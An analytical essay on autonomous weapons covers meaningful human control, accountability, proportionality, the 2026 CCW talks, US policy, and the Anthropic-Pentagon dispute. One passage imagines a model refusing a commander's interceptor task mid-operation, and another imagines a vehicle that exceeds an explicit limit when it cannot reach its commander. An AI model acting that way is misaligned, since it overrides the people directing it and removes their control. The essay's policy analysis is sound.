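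*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. By that definition, nobody can defend a fully autonomous weapon by showing that people control it well, because a weapon under such control isn't fully autonomous. The dispute is then about what counts as meaningful control.

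The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed in 2014 that a person must be fully aware of the situation in the target area, have time to deliberate about the target, and be able to abort the attack quickly. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre pointed out in a 2015 primer that since the catapult, people have attacked targets they could not observe in real time, so much ordinary warfare would fail a standard this strict. They proposed that operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful, and be properly trained on a weapon that engineers have designed and tested for effective control. They did not require that operators be able to abort an attack.

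The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), adds modern examples. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range, and soldiers who lay down barrage fire aim at an area rather than at particular people. These examples show that a strict standard would be new, but not that it would be wrong. It also matters that a torpedo is very unlikely to encounter a civilian submarine.

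The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in 2018, with two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may blame them for what it does.

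Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to circle over 100 square kilometres for two hours and dive at any transmitter whose signal matches an enemy air-defence radar. The commander wants to destroy the radars because they threaten aircraft, but also wants to spare anyone who is not fighting. The munition responds to the first reason, since it attacks radars and ignores mobile-phone masts, but not to the second. If the enemy parked a radar in a hospital courtyard, the commander would probably hold back, but the munition would dive because the signal is the same. It therefore fails the tracking condition. Engineers could load a map of hospitals, but the munition would still dive at a radar with a school bus stopped beside it. The commander could meet the condition without changing the software by sending the munition over a desert where there is nobody to spare.

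Suppose the engineer who wrote a munition's software knows that it confuses a type of civilian weather radar with a military one, but does not know where the army will use it. The commander knows that there is a weather station in the area, but has been told only that the munition "finds radars". Together they know enough to foresee an attack on the station, but neither could foresee it alone, so the attack fails the tracing condition. A one-page warning from the engineer would fix this. The munition would still confuse the radars, but a commander who launched it despite the warning would know the risk and be responsible for the attack.

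The two conditions explain why an abort button may be neither sufficient nor necessary for control, but neither condition has a threshold for when it is met. Every weapon is insensitive to some facts that matter, and the tracking condition sets no limit on how many it may miss. It is also unclear whose reasons count, since a munition sent by a commander who wants to destroy hospitals could respond perfectly to his reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven exclude his reasons by restricting the condition to relevant moral reasons, but the condition then measures whether the weapon does the right thing as much as whether anyone controls it.

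### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that control is the wrong thing to demand. They take control to mean that an operator directly oversees a machine and can intervene, and they object that this slows the machine to human speed and needs a radio link that the enemy can jam. They would instead extend to machines the practice of "mission command", in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and leaves them to work out how. They credit the term "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who proposed modelling instructions to machines on the instructions patients leave about their future medical care.

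Hepworth and colleagues give the fictional example of an uncrewed ground vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and orders the vehicle to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the route, and the detour would add 7%. When its message fails to get through, the vehicle takes the detour. The commander learns of this partway through and approves. They regard this as mission command working properly, because the vehicle served the purpose of its orders when it could not consult the commander about the details.

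Command would therefore permit a machine to exceed an explicit limit because nobody answered. This is sensible for an ambulance, since waiting could kill the patient. But suppose the commander has told the radar munition to ask before attacking anything outside its area, and it detects a radar two kilometres beyond the boundary while the enemy is jamming the link. The mission's purpose is to destroy radars, so by the same logic the munition should attack. Here waiting would usually mean losing only a target, while attacking might destroy something the commander had deliberately excluded. Hepworth and colleagues intend their concept to cover weapons, but the evacuation is their only worked example. A version for weapons would need limits that the machine may never exceed, whatever it infers about the commander's purpose.

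They also concede that mutual trust, one of the foundations of mission command, cannot exist between a person and a machine. Researchers have measured how well people understand machines, but Hepworth and colleagues say nobody has defined or measured how well a machine understands its orders. An officer can tell a lieutenant to "avoid unnecessary risk to civilians" because the two share years of training and ordinary life. The proposal depends on machines being able to follow such an order, which critics doubt.

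### Who answers for a wrongful attack

Hepworth and colleagues deny that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap, because there is always a chain of people who decided to use them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn do create such a gap. People are normally responsible for a machine if they know how it behaves and can control it. If the machine changes its own rules as it operates, neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do, so Matthias concluded that neither can fairly be blamed.

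In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. He argues that no one could justly be held responsible, because the programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could make unexpected choices, the commander did not order the attack, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow thinks armies may wage war only if someone can justly be held responsible for each such death, so he concludes that using the aircraft would be unethical.

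The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for what they deploy, much as the owner of a badly trained dog is responsible for letting it loose in a park. Sparrow considered this and thought it unfair to blame an officer for the weapon's choice, which the officer could not control. But the officer did control the launch, and it is fair to blame someone for taking a risk they knew about or should have checked. If the testers concealed the risk, they deserve the blame.

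It is harder to hold someone responsible under criminal law. As Heller explains, a court can generally convict someone of a war crime only if they acted with intent, knowledge or, in some cases, recklessness. When a well-tested weapon kills civilians in a way nobody expected, nobody has committed a crime. But a soldier who sincerely mistakes an ambulance for a tank has not committed one either, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. Heller therefore thinks critics have to show that autonomous weapons would kill civilians without anyone being criminally liable more often than soldiers do.

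He also answers the objection that so many people contribute to an autonomous weapon that each can blame the others. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones. The officer who launched it did not know it could make this mistake, but the programmer did, so a court could convict the programmer of aiding a war crime. That charge is awkward because the officer committed no crime for the programmer to aid, though a court might treat the officer as the programmer's unwitting instrument. Prosecutors would also have to find the programmer and prove what he or she knew.

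Heller's comparison with soldiers works well for a single mistake. A commander who keeps deploying a soldier or a weapon that has attacked civilians can no longer plead ignorance. But a fleet with a shared fault could make dozens of wrongful attacks before the commander heard of the first, and there might be no one to blame for any of them. People also want more from responsibility than criminal punishment. An army can ask a soldier why he fired, and he can admit that he was wrong. Governments could compensate victims without proof of fault, but compensation would not explain to a family why a classifier's score passed its threshold.

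### Judging proportionality in advance

The laws of war prohibit an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Human Rights Watch and several legal scholars argue that no machine can make this judgement, because the value of a target depends on the circumstances and there is no common unit for comparing it with a life. Heller agrees that machines will struggle to assess military advantage, though he doubts that soldiers are much good at it either. He says armed forces have methods for estimating civilian harm that programmers could build into a weapon.

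A more practical reply is that the commander can make the judgement before launch, so the munition doesn't have to. Suppose the radar munition endangers anyone within 30 metres. In farmland with 20 people per square kilometre, scattered at random, an average of 0.06 people would be that close to a given radar. In a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, the average would be 14. A commander can decide that the first figure is acceptable and the second is not, and limit the munition's area to the farmland.

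However, the proportionality judgement can become outdated. Refugees may stop for the night beside a radar because it is next to a road. The military advantage of destroying the radar can also disappear if the aircraft it threatened have already flown home. Heller points out that conventional weapons have the same problem, since a cruise missile may fly for 15 minutes while civilians move around its target. But the munition in the example can circle for up to two hours. The proportionality argument is therefore a good reason to restrict autonomous weapons to short missions over ground where little is likely to change, but a weaker reason to require a person to approve each shot.

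### Machines without fear and soldiers without sleep

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. They would feel no fear or anger, and because they would not need to protect themselves, they could hold fire when a soldier would shoot first to be safe. Programmers would store the laws of war as fixed constraints, and changing them would require two people's agreement. Arkin argues that such machines need not be perfect to improve on soldiers, who behave worse than people like to think. He cites a US Army survey from the war in Iraq in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

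Heller supports this with decades of psychological research. In his view, critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps his emotions in check. In one study he cites, soldiers who had spent 49 minutes on a demanding mental task were 16% more likely to shoot at the wrong target. High anxiety reduced the accuracy of experienced infantry by 20% to 40%. Police officers whom researchers had made anxious made the wrong decision about whether to shoot in almost 20% of cases, nearly twice as often as when calm. Army Rangers and Navy SEALs who went through simulated combat with little sleep performed worse on mental tests than drunk people. Training does not seem to help much, since experienced naval officers assessing approaching aircraft in a simulator showed the same biases as trainees.

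The same limits affect anyone who supervises a weapon in combat, and supervisors also tend to trust the machine too much or too little. Heller therefore prefers what the engineer Mary Cummings calls meaningful human certification. Before the fighting, when they had time to think, people would choose a lawful class of target and establish that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. Nobody would have to approve each attack.

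Heller's evidence makes it hard to believe in the idealised soldier, but it does not show that machines do better, because the studies compare people under stress with calm people, not with machines. His evidence about machines is much thinner. It includes a system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy and a security product that recognised certain guns with nearly 95% certainty. Neither result involved smoke or an enemy trying to deceive the system.

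Even 95% accuracy could be disastrous. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of armed people and 95% of unarmed people, and it scans a market where 10 out of 1,000 people are armed. It will flag nine or ten of the armed people and about 50 of the others, so about five out of six people it flags will be unarmed. A soldier with the same accuracy would make the same mistakes, but could walk closer or ask a question.

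Certification also moves human error to an earlier stage without removing it. The engineers who chose the Patriot's broad criteria for identifying missiles were presumably calm and rested, but those criteria still contributed to the system shooting down a British Tornado jet. People who certify a weapon may face deadlines or work for the company that sells it, and their mistakes affect every copy of the weapon.

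Arkin's best argument is that a machine can wait before firing, but so can a person flying a drone from a safe distance. The pilot has no reason to fire in self-defence and can look again. The advantage comes from having no soldier in danger, which requires autonomy only when jamming, speed or the number of weapons makes remote control impossible.

### A fair comparison

Human Rights Watch described a frightened mother who runs after her two children as they play with toy guns near a soldier. It argued that a soldier would recognise the game, while a machine might detect only one person running towards it and two people with weapons. Heller concedes that a person would be better than a machine at recognising play if the guns looked real. But in his version of the example, the children are 15 and the soldier, a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die, might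 well shoot.

Human Rights Watch uses the example of a good soldier and Heller that of a desperate one, but neither example shows how often each kind of mistake occurs. Heller thinks machines should comply with the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers do, and that even most critics who argue from results accept this standard. But one of the definitions he quotes in support refers to "a competent and conscientious human soldier", and a machine could outperform the average soldier without matching a conscientious one. A government deciding whether to send soldiers or machines tomorrow should consider the soldiers it actually has, as Heller does, but it should compare them with machines that already exist. His argument relies on machines that engineers may eventually build.

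A fair trial would put soldiers as tired and frightened as they would be in combat, remote pilots, and autonomous weapons through the same encounters. Some of the people they met would be surrendering, some would be civilians behaving oddly, and an opposing team would be free to use decoys and disguises. Researchers would count wrongful attacks and missed targets, and check whether the errors were scattered or clustered. If soldiers wrongly fired in 2% of encounters and machines in 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 encounters per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible in simulation but very difficult in the field, and the result would apply only to conditions like those in the trial.

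Such a trial could settle whether autonomous weapons break the laws of war less often per encounter, but not how many encounters there would be. If an army makes 100 attacks with a 2% error rate, two will be wrongful on average. If it switches to machines that err half as often but uses them for 400 attacks, four will be. Israel's experience with The Gospel, which sharply increased the number of targets, suggests that such an increase in attacks is a realistic concern.

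The trial would also miss deliberate atrocities. Human Rights Watch calls compassion a key safeguard against the killing of civilians. Heller replies that compassion cannot prevent mistakes, and cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. He adds that soldiers ordered to massacre civilians seem more likely to obey than refuse, whereas programmers could make a machine refuse. But a government that wanted a massacre would control the programmers, and probably both of the people who could authorise a change to Arkin's constraints. It would need far fewer people to cooperate if the killing were automated. Even if most soldiers would obey, some might refuse or talk to journalists, and automation would remove that check.

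### Objections that would survive a perfect weapon

Objections to autonomous weapons can be sorted by whether they would still apply to a weapon that always complied with the laws of war. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus imagines such a weapon and still opposes its use. The worries about recognising surrender and about proportionality would disappear. The responsibility gap would also close, since there would be no wrongful attacks to answer for. But no real weapon will be perfect, and for Sparrow even one death without a responsible person is too many, so improvements would make the gap matter less often without removing his objection.

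An autonomous weapon that always obeyed the law could still kill people whom a human might spare, because the law permits killing an enemy soldier who is no immediate threat. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather in the open and decided to scare him away instead of shooting him. Leveringhaus thinks people should keep the freedom not to pull the trigger. Heller answers that the German may have gone on to kill others, and that nearly 90% of soldiers do fire when they are entitled to. Mercy therefore saves few lives, but this does not refute Leveringhaus, whose concern is whether people are able to choose mercy.

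The claim that killing by algorithm violates human dignity applies however reliable the weapon is. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot respect the gravity of taking a life. He thought a person should make a new decision each time, because otherwise the victim is treated as an object to be processed by a machine. Heller replies that the machine does not decide anything, because people chose what kinds of target it would attack. He also argues that a bomber crew at 25,000 feet treats the people below as just as faceless, and that victims rarely know whether a person or a program aimed the missile.

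Someone who believes in the dignity argument can accept all of this and conclude that high-altitude bombing is wrong too. They can also distinguish the two cases, because the bomber's crew could find out that there was a school below and turn back. Heller admits that the argument can't be rebutted, since people either accept its premises or don't. But anyone who holds it without exceptions must prefer a soldier who would kill ten civilians by mistake to a machine that would kill one. Sparrow, who has also defended a version of the dignity argument, acknowledges that saving civilian lives would be a strong reason to use the machine. The argument also applies only to attacks on people, so it gives little reason to forbid a ship's gun from shooting at missiles.

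Greater reliability would strengthen one objection to autonomous weapons. Governments, particularly democratic ones, are reluctant to start wars in which many of their soldiers will die. Machines that fight in place of soldiers would weaken that restraint, and machines that also spared civilians would weaken it further. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection, but he replies that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, and that a ban would protect peace by keeping soldiers in danger, including those defending their country against an invasion. This is a good reply to a ban justified on this ground alone, but it does not reduce the risk that weapons which make each attack more lawful will lead to more wars.

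## What governments, courts and AI companies have decided

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Almost every government accepts that the existing laws of war apply to these weapons, but those laws don't specify how much control a person must have over them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that governments have yet to agree on a protocol on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

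### From discussion to a draft text

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013 and set up a group of governmental experts in 2016. The group adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the members told it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that opposed a treaty could help write the text without committing to one.

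The group's chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as states objected. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opened with the condition that no part had reached consensus until the whole text had. A state could therefore withdraw its support for an early paragraph because it disliked a later one.

Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament monitoring group, reported that 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text in September 2025. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, reported that more than 70 were ready by August 2026, including 66 CCW members. Those 66 are just over half of the convention's 128 members, and the convention requires all members to agree.

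### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The following week, In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript that is not an official record. He said the report defines lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that the laws of war apply to them, and requires control and human judgement to ensure that their use is lawful. It also contains measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

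The report partly accepts the worry about opacity. It requires only that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. In den Bosch had weakened this requirement the day before the report was adopted because he thought it difficult to ensure that anyone actually understands a weapon, according to another United Nations transcript. An army could meet the requirement without knowing how a classifier arrives at its scores, as long as it knew roughly what the weapon would attack and where.

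The definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. In den Bosch said this on 4 September, in a statement that the United Nations also transcribed. On a plain reading, a drone that can select and attack targets by itself is covered even if its manufacturer sells it for reconnaissance. He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". Like the American directive's semi-autonomous category, the exception covers a group that the attack's planners have chosen themselves, but not a general class of target. This would make it harder to argue that the drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike was only semi-autonomous, since software apparently chose the object to hit.

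### The argument over control

In March 2026, the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", as ThePrint reported. The United States objected to the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead. By the group's last week, the chairman had reversed the order to "control and human judgment", and delegations spent hours on the new wording.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one afternoon's debate, records their reasons. Israel preferred the new order because it thought "human judgment and control" sounded like a single requirement for continuous supervision. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" before it might include a machine controlling itself. It also thought judgement should come first, because people decide what the law requires and then use control to carry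 out that decision. The United States and Türkiye both used the new phrase when they described the agreed text, so the text appears to follow the order Israel preferred.

A more important disagreement was whether a judgement made before launch is enough. A commander may check the area around a radar and launch a munition to find and attack it, only for civilians to arrive beside the radar afterwards. The chairman's draft allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the expected effects that the attack would be lawful. Norway and Pakistan objected that the check before launch could meet this condition even if the commander later saw the civilians and couldn't stop the munition. They favoured an Irish proposal that people must remain able to act on their judgement while the weapon operates.

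Pakistan distinguished taking care from being able to intervene. Under a text that requires only care, a commander who took great care but could not intervene would still comply. Israel thought the chairman's draft was already too strict because it could require a human determination for each use. Israel wanted the text to require a lawful outcome and leave open how people achieve it.

Singapore argued that nobody could meet the Irish standard in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. Norway replied that the standard requires only that people can apply a new judgement to the weapon when the law calls for one, rather than constant control. This is a good answer for the ship's gun, because the law requires only feasible precautions and nobody can feasibly reconsider in a few seconds. For a munition that flies for two hours, the standard would require a working link, a short search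 time, or an area that civilians are unlikely to enter.

The ICRC took a position between these two. It told the group that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a particular attack. A timer can provide that control as well as an operator can. The ICRC therefore treated the draft's limits on targets, duration and area as the minimum for every autonomous weapon. Israel called them a list of practical tools that a state may use where appropriate. The chairman worded the list so that it was neither clearly mandatory nor clearly optional, which Norway called "quite clever". But this wording leaves each army to decide the main practical question, which is whether it must apply the limits.

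Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted to restore a reference to the number of attacks a weapon may make before someone reauthorises it. The draft mentioned only the broader "scale of operation".

### What the agreement left out

Several governments accepted the report but regretted what had been removed from it. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama said the report lacked ethical considerations and practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. France listed subjects that needed more work, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission, and the details of testing.

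In late September the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that the American and Russian delegations had spent about 15 hours amending the text and had removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. This report is hard to reconcile with the debate earlier that week, in which even supporters of stronger wording accepted indirect control. A duty to check every target would have prohibited most autonomous weapons. RBC-Ukraine may have been loosely describing a weaker safeguard. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the agreed text was not yet public when campaigners first criticised it, so such claims were hard to check.

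The agreement is also not binding. Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new obligations, and that even sentences with "must" apply to each state only to the extent of its existing duties. Türkiye added that the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide how people control them. Its claim about harm resembles Ronald Arkin's, but Russia has published no records to support it. Israel also considers existing law sufficient, and argues that people can exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its limits, plan a mission and activate it.

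The United States said the experts needed more time to explain how existing legal rules apply and when an army must review a modified weapon again. It proposed voluntary exchanges about national practice and smaller groups for technical questions. These proposals are reasonable, and the exchanges might reduce the danger of two automated forces misreading each other. But governments have little reason to volunteer the information that matters most, such as the rules under which their weapons open fire.

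In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) supported the draft's ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It regards this as a way of applying the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. In an accompanying article, the ICRC (2026) asked for the draft to also ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A school, by contrast, is a military objective only while soldiers are using it. A classifier may be able to recognise a tank, but a picture of a school seldom shows whether soldiers are inside.

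Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots cited unlawful killings, algorithmic bias and the erosion of accountability. They accused some states of using the consensus rule to block progress, and demanded a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty.

In the September debate, governments disagreed about whether a check before launch is enough. They would not have disagreed if the law already settled how much control people need, which weakens the claim that existing law is enough. A new rule could settle the question, but it would be of limited use unless the armies deploying these weapons accepted it, and the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia belonged to a government that rejects new rules.

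Supporters of a treaty could avoid Russia's veto by negotiating outside the CCW. Other governments did this with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which led many armies to destroy their stocks even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But several European countries near Russia have recently left that treaty, which suggests that members may abandon such a ban when they feel threatened by a neighbour that never accepted it.

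### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions, but the resolutions don't bind governments. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 93% |
| First Committee, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 91% |
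| First Committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | 92% |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 93% |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | 92% |

The share of states in favour has barely changed while the resolutions have become more demanding. The 2023 text asked for governments' views and a report by the secretary-general. Russia and India voted against it, and China, Israel and Türkiye were among those that abstained, according to the United Nations. The next resolution set up talks in New York open to every state, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). In 2025 the committee called on CCW members to finish their text "with a view to future negotiations", in the UN General Assembly's words. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reported broad support. Support appeared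 to drop from the year before because eight fewer states took part. The full Assembly passed the resolution on 1 December, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The ICRC describes the October 2026 text as a call to negotiate an instrument.

Voting for a non-binding resolution commits a government to little. Far fewer than 163 states pressed for binding rules at the meeting in Geneva the following month.

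Opinion polls have a similar limitation, because people who oppose autonomous weapons in the abstract may accept them during a war. Ipsos surveyed people in 28 countries for campaigners at the end of 2020, and about three in five opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. But in a 2016 survey experiment by Michael Horowitz, Americans became more willing to use such weapons if this would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if they feared that others were doing so.

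### The Review Conference of November 2026

CCW members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), Russian objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation was deliberately prolonging the discussions, while the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept. The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

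Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to AFP in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The Guardian, as relayed by RBC-Ukraine, reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement. France had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, so it may have preferred a non-binding agreement because that could win consensus. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a treaty within a year.

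Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference replaced it with "develop", as Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted that the conference had missed an opportunity.

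Both descriptions are fair. The new mandate is for an instrument itself, rather than for elements of one as before. But any member can still insist in 2028 that the instrument be voluntary, so opponents of binding rules have made no irreversible concession.

### The American directive

In the United States, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American government explained in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and the mission. On this account, human judgment means that people are involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they don't have to steer it or approve each shot.

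The directive therefore mainly sets requirements for design and testing. Engineers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. It must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt for further instructions. Operators must be able to understand its displays and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The people who use the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the laws of war.

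Under these rules, an officer could send the radar munition over an empty desert for two hours without approving any particular attack. The officer would exercise judgement by choosing the place, the time and the type of target. A munition that could not stay inside its area would fail the requirement even if someone were watching it on a screen. The directive thus relies mostly on limits and testing to contain the damage from errors.

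It also covers lost radio links, but only for some weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle can avoid the senior review for autonomous weapons only if it will not choose new targets after losing contact. An army can still have a drone that finds its own target when the enemy jams the link, but it must submit the drone for that review.

The standard sets no maximum error rate, search area or flight time. A commander with vague intentions could satisfy it more easily than one with precise intentions. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. The rules are internal, so the Pentagon can rewrite them without asking Congress. In June 2026 the president ordered an update, which was due by 3 September. The requirements described here come from the last major revision, in January 2023, and may no longer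 apply after the update.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In a 2022 paper for the review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of and involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

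The pledge with Xi is narrower than the 2022 wording because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind it. A president could make that decision personally and still rely on a false alarm like the Soviet one of 1983, so the 2022 wording is more useful against false alarms. Neither pledge came with inspections, and no outsider can check how the warning systems work.

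In late 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. The First Committee approved it by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United Nations reports a later vote of 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, six of the nine nuclear-armed states.

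Three of those six had made the 2022 pledge, so their votes don't show that they want machines to launch missiles. They may have objected to other parts of the text, or to letting states without nuclear weapons set conditions for those that have them. Still, a government can reinterpret a pledge made on its own terms more easily than a rule it shares with other states.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

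The American company Anthropic let the Pentagon use its model Claude for intelligence and planning, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit all lawful uses. It said it did not want to use AI for either prohibited purpose, but that a company should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a statement on 26 February 2026. He said that current AI models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He didn't object to partly autonomous weapons, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be necessary for national defence. More reliable models could therefore remove his objection, but not the objection that killing by algorithm violates human dignity.

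Anthropic's warning deserves some weight because the company knows its models better than its customers do. The warning is also consistent with the finding that models often change their answer when asked the same question about a crisis again. But neither the warning nor the finding shows how often Claude would attack the wrong target as part of a particular weapon, which only tests of that weapon could measure.

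On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage or spy on government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In March a federal judge in California suspended the measures challenged in her court, finding that they were probably meant to punish the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute.

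The later rulings were also split. Anthropic won in August, but on 25 September an appeals court ruled against it on a different statute. The rulings are compatible because the government can lack authority under one law and have it under another. Both statutes concern the risks of buying from a supplier, so the judges did not have to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets or whether it should be allowed to.

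### A supplier's limits and a commander's assurance

Anthropic and the Pentagon both said they wanted control, but they meant different things by it. For Anthropic, control included a supplier's power to rule out uses its product is unfit for. For the Pentagon, it meant that commanders would know a tool would do what they ordered.

Suppose an officer uses a model to assign interceptors to incoming missiles, and the model refuses because it classifies the task as autonomous killing. The officer has lost control over that decision, and people may die as a result. In a related argument, the government warned in court that Anthropic could alter or disable its model during an operation. Anthropic replied that it could not do this to a model running on the military's own classified systems.

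The Pentagon's worry is a much stronger objection to refusals trained into a model than to limits in a supplier's contract, because a commander can read a contract in advance and choose another tool. A contract term binds the people who plan the system, and the software still follows their instructions. A trained refusal can take effect in the middle of an operation, possibly in a situation that the model's trainers never considered.

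Assurance that a weapon will obey also does little to protect the people it might wrongly attack, because a perfectly obedient weapon carries out mistaken orders as reliably as sound ones. The supplier may know of faults that the officer doesn't, so sharing test results would help, and neither side would have to give the other a veto.

The dispute is also about who should have the final word. Accountability favours the Pentagon, because an elected government answers to voters and courts for its wars, while a company answers mainly to its owners and can change its terms at any time. But an "all lawful uses" standard protects people only as far as the law does, and governments have failed over the past three years to agree on what the law requires of autonomous weapons.

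### What other companies accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The wording it published bars the military from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This is much weaker than Anthropic's prohibition because it bans only what other rules already ban, and Directive 3000.09 allows some weapons to select and attack targets without a person's approval. OpenAI said the agreement refers to the rules as they stood at the time, so a later change in policy would not loosen it.

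Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses. Google's agreement, as The Information described it in April, stated that the military should not use its models for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, but gave Google no right to veto lawful decisions. As written, this limit is broader than OpenAI's because it applies even when no other rule requires human control. However, the Pentagon would probably decide what counts as "appropriate".

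OpenAI also insisted on running its models in data centres and not on the weapons themselves, which may matter more than the wording. A drone cut off from its operators by jamming cannot reach a model in a data centre, so the model could not choose the drone's targets. This protection will weaken if other suppliers offer capable models that fit on a drone's own computer. It also doesn't prevent a model in a data centre from assigning targets to a whole fleet while radio links are working.
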